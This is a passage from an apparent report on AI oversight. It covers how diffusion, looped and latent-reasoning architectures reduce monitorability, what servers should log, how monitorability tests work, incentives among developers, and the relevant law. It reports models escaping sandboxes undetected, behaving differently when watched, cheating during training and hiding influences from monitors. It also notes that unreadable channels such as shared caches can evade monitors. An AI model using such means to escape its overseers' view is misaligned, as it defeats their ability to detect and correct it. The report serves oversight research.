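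Engels and colleagues mostly established that people can read the model's individual states. They use "algorithmic transparency" to mean understanding the process that leads from one state to the next, and they conclude that this is harder for diffusion models. The technical report therefore overstates their findings when it cites this work as showing that the model keeps its algorithmic transparency.

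### Token-only and latent-carrying diffusion

Redwood Research divides diffusion models by what they pass between steps. LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens, some of them masked. Each step therefore begins and ends with text, which keeps their NLS depth low. DiffusionGemma and CADD pass vectors alongside the tokens, and Plaid works on noisy versions of the token vectors. Redwood classifies all three as having high NLS depth, regardless of what interpretability tools may find in them.

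For DiffusionGemma as released, Engels and colleagues have the stronger case, since two groups reduced the vectors to a few likely tokens and the model still worked. But this depends on Google DeepMind having started from a model that had learned to write ordinary text and having designed the vectors as averages of word vectors. Engels and colleagues accept that a different design, or much more reinforcement learning, could make such vectors far less readable. Redwood's classification is therefore the safer starting point for a new, untested model.

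Redwood suspects that even token-only models, which lack these vectors, will reason less legibly than ordinary models because the work is spread over the whole passage. It also suspects that heavy reinforcement learning would make this worse. The "Gold" example supports the concern about legibility, since the vanishing digit was an ordinary token on the canvas. A low depth figure for a token-only model also holds only if the intermediate canvases are available to read. If the server discards them, an investigator has only the final text.

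### What a server would have to log

The table gives estimated log sizes for DiffusionGemma, assuming 12 steps per canvas, four bytes per token, and two bytes per probability or vector entry. Hard passages that use all 48 steps would need four times as much storage for everything except the final text.

| What the server saves | One canvas (256 tokens) | 100,000 tokens of output |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | 1 kilobyte | 0.4 megabytes |
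| Canvas at every step | 12 kilobytes | 5 megabytes |
| Eight likeliest tokens and their probabilities at every step | 147 kilobytes | 58 megabytes |
| Vectors at every step | 17 megabytes | 6.7 gigabytes |
| All probabilities at every step | 1.6 gigabytes | 630 gigabytes |

The canvas at every step is the most useful item to log for its size. The vectors start at zero, and each new set depends only on the context, the previous canvas and the previous vectors. An auditor with the weights, the prompt, the canvases and the sampler's settings could therefore rebuild the vectors one step at a time, apart from rounding differences. The log should also use one bit per position to mark which tokens the server kept and which it filled in at random, or a reader might mistake noise for something the model wrote. This requires only a small software change. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither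 Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded which positions the model accepted at each step by adding a few instructions to the public sampling code.

Overseers without the weights would also need the most likely tokens. Storing them would take only 58 megabytes for a long task, but a monitor that read every canvas would process 12 times as much text, and one that read eight candidates for every position would process almost 100 times as much. Engels and colleagues describe this extra processing as a limit of their method and suggest filtering out tokens that match or resemble the final text. In the "Gold" example, such a filter could keep the missing 3 in the text the monitor reads.

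Speed also makes live monitoring harder. At 1,500 tokens a second, DiffusionGemma finishes a canvas in about 0.17 seconds. A monitor gets a complete passage to judge, which is easier than judging half a sentence, but a second language model that reasons before it answers would take much longer than 0.17 seconds. Developers who chose diffusion for its speed would be tempted to release the text first and check it later. For high-stakes tasks, they could instead use the same weights to generate text from left to right, with accuracy between that of DiffusionGemma's diffusion mode and the original Gemma 4. A service that uses both modes should log which one produced each response.

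## Assessing the cost to oversight before adopting a design

A developer can estimate most of these losses before it commits to a design. Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect chain-of-thought monitoring, but a full assessment also has to cover actions, logs and replay. The developer can review the design on paper before training, then test small models, and then repeat the tests at full scale before release. Each stage costs much more than the one before it, and Redwood Research points out that it is cheaper for a company to drop an architecture early in its research. Developers should therefore identify as many of the losses as they can during the review on paper.

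### Before training

The review starts with a list of the records that the new design would remove. The developer can take a realistic task, such as a two-day coding job, go through it event by event, and write down what each overseer could read under the old design and the new one. For each lost record, it then needs to know whether a log would help:

| What happens to the record | Example | Can a log restore it? |
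|---|---|---|
| It exists as text, but nobody saves it | Intermediate canvases in a diffusion model | Yes |
| The server saves it, but only the developer can read it | Encrypted reasoning | Only with an access agreement |
| It exists only as vectors | Coconut's continuous thoughts | The numbers, but not their meaning |
| The model never produces it | Reasoning between grouped tool calls | No |

The developer should also calculate opaque serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that their program for calculating it supports only some operations, so the developer may have to work out a formula by hand for an unusual design. Sheffield and colleagues consider the highest depth used in practice the most important figure to track when the number of loops can vary. The review therefore has to cover deployment settings as well as the architecture, and a developer that reviewed a model at two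 loops should not ship it with eight.

Low depth is not enough to justify approving a design. Redwood Research notes that agents could exchange a worrying amount of unreadable information by sharing parts of their KV caches while adding little depth, so the developer has to list every channel between agents as well as measure depth. Measuring depth also doesn't reveal shared passwords, encrypted summaries or missing tool logs.

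The developer should write down the largest loss it would accept on each measure before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever loss the finished model has. These maximums should leave room for error, because UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limitations as poorly understood.

### Tests on small matched models

Next, the developer trains pairs of small models that differ only in the proposed change, and compares them at equal capability and at equal training compute. It needs to measure what the models can do without written reasoning, how accurate a monitor is, how often auditors find planted faults, and how often replay succeeds.

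The no-CoT time horizon is one measure of ability without written reasoning. Redwood Research suggests comparing the gain in this ability with the gain in overall ability, using a scale that combines many benchmarks. If earlier models gained about one point without written reasoning for every point they gained overall, and the new design gains three, the design is probably moving reasoning out of the text, not just improving the model in general.

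To test auditors, researchers train a fault into both versions and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. For example, the model might skip safety checks when a task is running late. Redwood Research wants a full explanation to cover what the model does wrong, the motive behind it, what triggers it and what training caused it. The developer should score these parts separately, because a new design might leave the behavior easy to spot but make the motive much harder to find. Redwood Research also wants the faults to be at least as hard to audit as current production models, and admits this is difficult when researchers also need to know the right answer. UK AISI published the results of a similar test in December 2025, comparing ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly.

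The replay rate is the share of logged requests that produce the logged output when the developer runs them again. The developer should measure it on a server with ordinary traffic, because batch size can change the output. The developer should also report exact matches separately from outputs that only pass a tolerant test such as DiFR. Otherwise, a design that makes exact replay impossible could appear to have no effect on the replay rate.

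### How the monitorability tests work

The best-known tests of monitor accuracy come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2025. In all three types of test, researchers set up a case where they know the truth independently, then check whether a monitor can work it out from the model's reasoning, sometimes along with its answer or actions.

In an intervention test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without an added influence, such as a hint that the answer is B. They check that the influence changes the model's answers, since otherwise the monitor has nothing to find. The monitor then judges whether the influence affected the answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) reports four of these tests, each with a different influence: hints on science questions, incentives to give wrong answers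 to questions about dangerous knowledge, stored memories that could sway the model's advice, and suggestions that favored a wrong moral judgment.

In a process test, the monitor must work out how the model solved a problem. Van Deventer and colleagues used physics questions with known solution paths, each made up of specific theorems. The score is the share of correct answers for which the monitor finds at least one complete path.

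In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts a property of the model's response. For example, researchers ask the model about a chart but leave out the image, and the monitor predicts whether the response will mention that the chart is missing or answer the question anyway.

Intervention and outcome tests often use g-mean², the score from OpenAI's Astra evaluation, which is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses it as the main measure. Van Deventer and colleagues report its square root for their outcome test. A g-mean² of 0.72 has a square root of 0.85, so a developer comparing published results has to check which measure each study used.

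Engels and colleagues report that Guan's team found monitors did much better with the reasoning text than without it, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Differences in reasoning length can therefore distort a comparison between designs. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test, and Engels and colleagues could not correct for this because neither model has an adjustable thinking budget. Shorter reasoning would tend to lower DiffusionGemma's scores, so the near tie between the models is slightly more reassuring about its architecture than it first appears.

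The tests that Engels and colleagues left out included five intervention tests in which at least one model did not respond enough to the added influence. A developer testing its own models can choose influences that work on both versions and train both to reason at adjustable lengths.

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, uses a measure closer to real monitoring. An agent has a side task that the monitor should catch, and the researchers count how often the agent completes it without being flagged, both when the monitor can see the agent's reasoning and when it can't. If hiding the reasoning doubled the missed runs for the old design but made no difference for the new one, the new design's reasoning would be useless to that monitor.

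### A test of extra loops

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang made one of the few public comparisons of this kind in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026). They used Ouro, a family of open-weight looped models from ByteDance, and increased the number of loops from the default four to six and eight without changing the weights. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess, and the monitor had to tell whether the model had relied on it. In the other three, the prompt gave a condition the model was supposed to take into account.

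Their score allows for answers the model would have got right anyway. If P₁ is the model's success rate with the guess and P₀ its success rate without it, then at least a share R of the successes with the guess depend on it:

R = (P₁ − P₀) / P₁

score = min(F / R, 1)

F is the share of those successes that the monitor flags. Suppose the model solves 80% of problems with the guess and 40% without it, so R is 0.5. A monitor that flags 35% of the successes then scores 0.7. The score doesn't count false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score a perfect 1.

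When the researchers told the 1.4-billion-parameter model to conceal the guess, increasing the loops from four to eight reduced the reasoning text's score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores changed little on the other five tasks. On most tasks, the model solved about as many problems with eight loops as with four, so weaker performance doesn't explain the decline.

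Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no systematic difference. That comparison is less informative because the models also differed in their training data and methods. The loop test controls for those differences, but it used eight loops, twice Ouro's default, and a model trained to use eight might behave differently. The results suggest that extra loops can help a model hide what influenced it when told to, at least on some tasks.

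The logic set had only 50 questions, which leaves a lot of room for chance. A developer needs enough cases to detect a loss that would matter. If a monitor catches a share p₁ of n bad runs under the old design and p₂ of n under the new one, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Suppose the monitor catches 80% of 200 bad runs under the old design and 74% of 200 under the new one. The estimated loss is six points, give or take about eight, so the true loss could be 14 points or zero. With 2,000 runs for each design, the margin of error falls below three points. A small test that finds no significant difference therefore doesn't show that two designs are equally easy to monitor. The developer should adopt the new design only if the whole range of plausible losses falls within the limit it set in advance.

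### Before deployment

The developer then repeats the measurements on the full-size model, using the reasoning effort, harness, loop count and compaction method that customers will get. Taylor and colleagues report that UK AISI has tracked the properties that monitorability depends on in its own pre-release tests, and that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

Results for one model do not reliably predict results for the next. In the sandbox test where Claude Mythos 5.2 had a 45% rate of undetected escapes, the newest model, code-named DERWENT, had a rate of 32%, according to 凤凰网. UK AISI has not disclosed who made DERWENT.

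The developer also has to confirm that its logs are complete. It can have an agent carry out a script of known actions, then compare the log with independent records, such as a database's own access log. If all 300 scripted actions appear, the developer can be about 95% confident that the log misses fewer than 1% of such actions, because a log that missed 1% would pass the test only about 5% of the time:

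0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The script should include the cases most likely to go wrong, such as failed calls, retries, discarded guesses, compactions and tasks that resume after a crash. An investigator who hasn't seen the script should then try to reconstruct it from the log alone. This can reveal that the log contains every event but doesn't show their order or what information the agent had at the time.

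Monitors also have to work wherever the company uses the new model. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose six claims for embedded evaluators to test, including that monitors cover all internal deployments, that they would detect an AI running inside the company but outside its control, and that they are trustworthy. A new architecture could undermine trust in the monitors if the developer builds them from the same model, because their reasoning would also be harder to check.

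### A worked comparison of three changes

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has a coding agent that completes 60% of its benchmark tasks and keeps the full context of each task. The company is considering running the model's layers twice, compressing long contexts into unreadable vectors, or letting programs make groups of tool calls.

| | Looping the layers twice | Unreadable compaction | Grouped tool calls |
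|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Agent completes 65% of tasks | Long tasks cost 20% less | Lookups cost 35% less |
| Record lost | Some written reasoning; monitor catches 80% of bad runs instead of 90% | What the agent knew after each compaction; investigators explain 50% of test failures instead of 80% | Reasoning between calls |
| Remedy | Train for more informative reasoning and improve action monitoring | Save the full context before each compaction and pin the rules | Log every call in the harness and make risky calls one at a time |
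| Remaining loss | Monitor catches 86% of bad runs | Investigators explain 65% of test failures | Agent overlooks an unexpected note in one of every 500 records |
| Cost of reversal | Four months and $150 million to train another model | Two weeks to test text summaries | One day to change a setting |

The company can adopt grouped tool calls for lookups with little risk. A log restores most of the record, the remaining loss affects few cases, and the company can reverse the change in a day if it proves worse than expected.

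A developer should compare a less readable design with the best readable way to get the same benefit, as well as with its current product. Suppose text summaries would reduce the cost of long tasks by 17% and let investigators explain 78% of failures. The company should then reject unreadable compaction, because it would save only three percentage points more and would raise the share of unexplained failures from 22% to 35%.

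The decision about looping is harder. A fall in detection from 90% to 86% means that the monitor misses 14 of every 100 bad runs instead of 10, a 40% increase. Suppose the company could train an ordinary model to complete 64% of tasks for an extra $20 million. Looping would then save $20 million and raise task completion by one percentage point, but the loss of oversight would take four months to undo. The company would have good reason to choose the ordinary model. If the ordinary model cost an extra $500 million, the case for looping would be much stronger, at least for low-risk tasks.

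The company would also need to check that its remedy works on the looped model. One possible remedy is the training method in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, which needs no monitor and so doesn't directly teach the model to get past one.

Testing each change separately could understate the total loss of oversight. The remedy for looping relies partly on watching the agent's actions, so it would work less well if grouped calls hid some of those actions from the monitor. The company should test every combination it plans to release.

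### Redwood Research's reporting proposal

A company could carry out this whole assessment without telling anyone the results. In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed what AI companies should report and how outsiders should check it. The proposal covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier, including prototypes the company never releases. The Hugging Face attack is a good reason to include prototypes, because most of the agents involved ran on one.

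Companies would publish the approximate range of opaque serial depth across these models, along with their method. They would also apply the method to open-weight models so that outsiders could interpret the figures. A third party would verify the report without needing to see the architecture. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees could be enough if employees also had a way to report wrongdoing to the third party. Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth is a partial version of such a report, but it included no method or independent verification.

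The companies would also share their evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability. This evidence would ideally include stress tests, in which researchers try to get models to reason or communicate in ways that monitors miss. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, with trade secrets removed. Redwood Research suggests a review about every six months, and possibly another whenever a new method greatly increases depth.

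Each company would also publish a policy that states which kinds of architecture it considers a threat to monitorability, what evidence it would need to accept one, and how it will weigh performance against monitorability. Redwood Research also wants companies to reveal roughly how much of their research computing power and staff they devote to these architectures. Outsiders could then debate a policy before the company has finished a model whose architecture would be expensive to change.

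The proposal is strongest on latent reasoning and communication between agents. It would do little to reveal missing tool logs or poor replay, so companies would have to report those separately. Interviews would work only if the people who understand the architecture spoke honestly. The proposal has no enforcement mechanism, but even a voluntary report would give outsiders more to check than a statement on social media.

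### Weaknesses of the assessment

Small models may be too weak for these tests. Wang and colleagues also tried Huginn and found that it rarely made meaningful use of the guess and didn't reliably follow instructions to conceal it. A developer that found no loss of monitorability in such a model would learn almost nothing about a frontier model.

The effects of a design may also grow with scale. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Training matched pairs at several sizes would help show whether the gap between them grows. A gap that doubles with each size is more worrying than a somewhat larger one that stays constant. Small models are more useful for rejecting a design than for approving one, so the developer still needs the full-scale tests.

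Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. 凤凰网 reports that UK AISI found that models sometimes changed their behavior depending on whether they were monitored. UK AISI has acknowledged that its sabotage tests cover a limited number of scenarios. Less readable designs make test awareness harder to detect, because researchers use a model's reasoning to check whether it suspects a test. A looped model might suspect tests as often as an ordinary one but write about it less, which would make its good behavior look more convincing than it should.

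Real cases of misbehavior are a useful check. Redwood Research suggests looking at whether the model's reasoning in those cases revealed its decision. Replay and log tests are less vulnerable because they depend mainly on the software around the model.

A single score can hide the most important loss. In the Ouro test, the logic score fell by 36 points, but the average score would have fallen by only eight if the five more stable tasks had not changed. Two monitors that make different errors can also get the same score. A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and clears 80% of innocent ones has the same g-mean² as one that catches 80% and clears 90%, but the second misses twice as many bad runs.

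Combined scores for controllability, a model's ability to shape its reasoning on request, have a similar problem. Among the 12 models Van Deventer and colleagues compared, those better at adding material to their reasoning or changing its style tended to score higher on the physics process test, while those better at leaving out a word or avoiding the first person tended to score lower. An average would hide this difference, though 12 models are too few to establish it firmly. Most models also scored near the maximum on two of the six monitoring tests and near the minimum on another, so those three tests could barely distinguish between models.

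A low controllability score can also mean that researchers did not try hard enough to bring out the ability. Qwen3-32B followed instructions about its reasoning only 8% of the time on average. When Van Deventer and colleagues prevented it from starting with "Okay" or "Alright", the rate rose to 25%, and adding an example raised it to 49%. A developer should therefore report each measure separately, along with how hard it tried to bring out the ability. A loss beyond the agreed limit on any one measure should be enough to reject the design.

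Companies may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would involve sharing some intellectual property but considers it strongly in the public interest. Disclosing a model's depth would reveal fairly little, because one model could be twice as deep as another for several reasons. The share of staff working on latent reasoning is more sensitive, since competitors would learn where a company expects progress. Companies could give the most sensitive details only to reviewers.

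Protecting secrets can also limit what reviewers test. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI's models as monitors for GPT-5 transcripts with visible reasoning. This kept the transcripts away from other companies' models, but it also prevented METR from comparing how well different companies' monitors read them.

### When a less readable design is justified

The best justification for adopting a design would be good evidence that overseers lose very little. DiffusionGemma comes closest to having this evidence among the designs that carry information in vectors, because its vectors proved mostly readable. Nobody has comparable evidence for a frontier model that reasons at length the way Coconut does. Until someone has it, developers have no good case for using such a model in high-stakes work.

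If the loss of oversight is larger, the design should have a substantial advantage over the best readable alternative, and full-scale tests should show that the remaining loss is within the limits the developer set before training. Someone outside the team that built the model should check those results. The advantage can be a safety benefit. For example, grouped tool calls can keep malicious instructions in a customer record from reaching the model.

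The intended use also matters. A less readable model is easier to justify for translating product descriptions, where people can check the output and correct mistakes, than for managing the developer's own servers. There, an agent could do lasting damage before anyone reacted, and investigators would need to know why it acted.

The developer should also keep its last readable model ready for use. It could then move risky tasks back to that model within a day and continue comparing the two designs as it discovered new kinds of failure. Without that model, reversing the decision would become harder every month, as customers built products that relied on abilities only the new model had.

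## Incentives, commitments and rules for developers

Competition can lead a developer to adopt a design even when the developer's own assessment of it is unfavorable. The company that adopts a faster or cheaper design keeps the savings, but the loss of oversight also puts others at risk, such as its customers and the companies that a badly monitored agent might attack. Once one developer has the cheaper design, its rivals have to match its prices or lose business. Davies and Bearman describe this as a coordination problem in which most frontier developers appear to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to give up a faster or cheaper design for it without knowing that its competitors will do the same.

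A small model with invented numbers shows how this works. Two companies, A and B, each choose between a readable design and a cheaper, less readable one. Switching to the cheaper design saves a company $30 million. If its rival hasn't switched, the company also takes $50 million of the rival's business. Each switch causes $120 million of expected harm, split equally between the company that switched, its rival and the public. The rival shares the harm because a serious incident could damage trust in the whole industry.

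| | B stays readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −$90 million, B: +$40 million |
| A switches | A: +$40 million, B: −$90 million | A: −$50 million, B: −$50 million |

Whatever B does, A is $40 million better off if it switches, and B is in the same position. So both switch, and each ends up $50 million worse off than if neither had. The private gain from switching is:

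gain = s + b − p

Here s is the saving, b is the business at stake, and p is the harm the company itself bears. The calculation excludes harm to anyone else.

### Why competition might not win

The argument fails if p is large enough, and developers do need monitoring for their own purposes. OpenAI learned from its models' reasoning text that they were cheating during training. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists the business value of readable reasoning as a reason to expect developers to keep it. ("Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in internal states.) Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* quotes OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, who wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now" in the company's safety strategy.

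The drawbacks of losing readable reasoning are real, but they may not deter developers much. A company sees a lower computing bill immediately and might not notice worse monitoring until something goes wrong. The commercial value of readable reasoning also comes mostly from its use inside the company, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already sell their models without showing customers the full text.

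The saving s could also be smaller than it looks. *13 Arguments* cites the lost parallelism and added delay of recurrent models, and notes that none of them worked at scale. The last point predates GPT-6 Astra, and the full-bandwidth transformer recovers much of the lost parallelism. The training penalty could also matter less over time because, as the same list notes, post-training is becoming more important relative to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, models already generate text one token at a time, so a design that must work step by step loses less there.

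Real companies also face this choice repeatedly. Each could hold back for as long as it saw the others holding back, but they keep their architectures secret and can misjudge one another. Pachocki said he responded to the reports about Astra to prevent a misunderstanding from starting a race toward unmonitorable models. Davies and Bearman argue that shared disclosure would assure each company that the others are holding back.

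Experts disagree about whether latent reasoning will spread. UK AISI interviewed people on both sides but doesn't say how many took each, and it published the results four months before Astra's release. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online debate, one participant guessed "25%?" for the chance that models with unbounded serial depth become a problem, and added that such a problem could quickly become very dangerous. The disagreement is a reason to negotiate limits early, because a company that doubts latent reasoning will ever be useful gives up little by promising not to use it.

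### What developers have promised

The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but they wrote in a personal capacity and did not commit their employers to its recommendations. They recommended that developers consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and explain the decision in the system card if they deploy the model. The paper sets no threshold for "monitorable", so the recommendation might not cover a looped model that still writes out much of its reasoning. Developers would also not have to explain their decision for a model they use only internally. The researchers deliberately left room for exceptions because a firm promise to preserve written reasoning in its present form could rule out better safety methods.

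The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include all four of those companies or their parents. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of serial steps, until interpretability offers similar insight. But all else is almost never equal, since developers consider the alternatives because they improve performance. The brief gives one example of a trade developers should reject, which is a slight gain in capability for much less legible reasoning. It doesn't cover large gains, and it allows other considerations to override the recommendation. It also sets no test for when interpretability is good enough.

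OpenAI promised in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but, as Gizmodo points out, it didn't explain how it would define the limit. The promise also has an exception if OpenAI finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI has broken the promise with a future model. A checkable version would specify a test, a minimum score and the models it covers. For example, OpenAI could promise not to use any model internally if a monitor with full context scores below 0.7 on a fixed set of tasks, and have an outside group run the tests.

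Google DeepMind researchers have publicly argued for stronger norms. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list norms around chain of thought among their team's highlights. According to Davies and Bearman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan went further in September, calling for commitments or possibly regulation to preserve transparent architectures. They would also require a developer that departs from written reasoning to show that its model is no harder to monitor. This is a proposal by two researchers, not a company pledge.

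Anthropic's most relevant statement is about what it will show evaluators and does not limit what it will build. Meta let evaluators read raw reasoning in METR's pilot assessment in early 2026, but this too gave access without limiting design. Chinese developers are the largest gap in these efforts. The 2025 paper lists no author who worked for one, and ByteDance has already released the looped Ouro models. If only American companies made a promise, they would still face the same pressure from abroad.

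### Promises about results or about architecture

Developers can commit to achieving a safety outcome or to restricting how they design models. The opening post in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes an outcome commitment. Developers would agree to use a model internally only if it fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after researchers have tried hard to bring out its abilities. The monitor could use any interpretability method the company uses in practice. A company that failed the test could improve its monitoring or undo the change that caused the failure. Nobody would therefore have to decide in advance whether written reasoning or interpretability will work better.

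Another participant objects that the test would come after training, when many people have worked on the model for months and want to release it, and when starting over with a different architecture would be extremely expensive. The company would probably make a partial repair and argue that it was sufficient. The participant adds that sabotage tests cover only the kinds of misbehavior researchers thought to include, while reasoning text can reveal others.

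The same participant warns that the evidence may arrive too late. A new architecture might make little difference at first but let unwritten reasoning improve faster from one generation to the next. Suppose the no-CoT time horizon grows 1.5 times per generation with the old design and doubles with the new one. The gap after one generation is only a factor of 1.33, and it takes four generations to exceed a factor of three:

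(2 / 1.5)⁴ ≈ 3.2

Astra's own horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, a 2.7-fold range. With estimates this imprecise, a company might depend heavily on the new design before anyone could show that it was worse.

The original poster replies that clear evidence of harm makes it easier to get a design withdrawn. That is true once the evidence exists, but it doesn't answer the objection about timing. A limit on architecture can apply before training, and it can be defined reasonably precisely in terms of opaque serial depth. But a ban on unbounded depth wouldn't stop a company from adding one more loop to each new model. A maximum depth that applies before training would work better alongside a monitoring test that applies before internal use. A binding agreement among competitors not to use a cheaper technique could lead to an antitrust case, which is one argument for putting such limits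 in law.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires an assessment of oversight simply because a developer has changed a model's architecture.

| Rule | Start date | Main duty | If the architecture changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | August 2026 for uses such as hiring; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | New assessment if an unplanned change affects compliance |
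| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Technical documentation, including architecture and key design choices | Updated documentation |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | New report if the model is "substantially modified" |

The EU's logging duty covers AI in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so it wouldn't normally apply to a coding agent inside an AI company. It requires logs of events and doesn't mention reasoning text, so a provider whose system reasoned entirely in vectors could probably comply by recording inputs, outputs and times. The rule on unplanned changes comes closest, in either law, to requiring a review when a system's architecture changes, because an update that broke the required logging would require a new assessment,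 though in most cases the provider carries out that assessment itself.

Developers of general-purpose models must instead document the architecture and the reasons for their main design choices. They have to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it. Many of the largest developers follow a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign. The code's documentation form recommends about 20 words for the description and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example, which would also fit a looped model.

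The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, is more demanding. It requires a risk report on each model and mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure. Developers must update the report if they have reason to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds. A serious loss of monitorability could require an update, but a new architecture doesn't automatically require one.

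SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. It also lets each developer describe how it decides when a model is "substantially modified". The law doesn't require it, but a company could write into its framework that any large increase in opaque serial depth counts as a substantial modification, and California could then hold the company to that rule.

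Pressure for stronger rules has grown since the summer. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published the day Astra was released, the lead sponsors of three state laws called recent misbehavior by AI agents "a warning shot". Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three federal proposals, none of which is law. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, but that is late to change its architecture. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn of a new design much earlier if their access included research prototypes.

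Beyond legal requirements, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers preserve text-based reasoning and memory where possible and keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behavior. Such logs would cover most of the logging gaps left by current laws, including grouped tool calls and compaction. UK AISI cannot enforce either recommendation.

### What embedded assessors can see and publish

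Voluntary access may give outsiders more information about architecture than these laws do. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It says it intends to share highly relevant architectural details, which makes access to them likely but not guaranteed. Anthropic and the evaluators are most likely to disagree about which details are relevant, since an evaluator may need to see a design to know whether it matters.

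OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group's access to architecture depends on the agreed scope of its work. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A model's loop count or cache-sharing rules would be obvious candidates for redaction.

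According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind has no comparable arrangement. It has said it may share raw reasoning "to bound latent capabilities" if this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Reasoning text alone wouldn't be enough to bound those capabilities, because an evaluator would also need to test what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

A report can still be useful when some details are redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the result of the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. An assessor could handle architecture in the same way, by publishing the depth figure that Redwood Research proposes and confirming that the withheld details wouldn't change the conclusion. Before anyone knew whether the figure was embarrassing,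 the access agreement would have to give the assessor the right to publish it.
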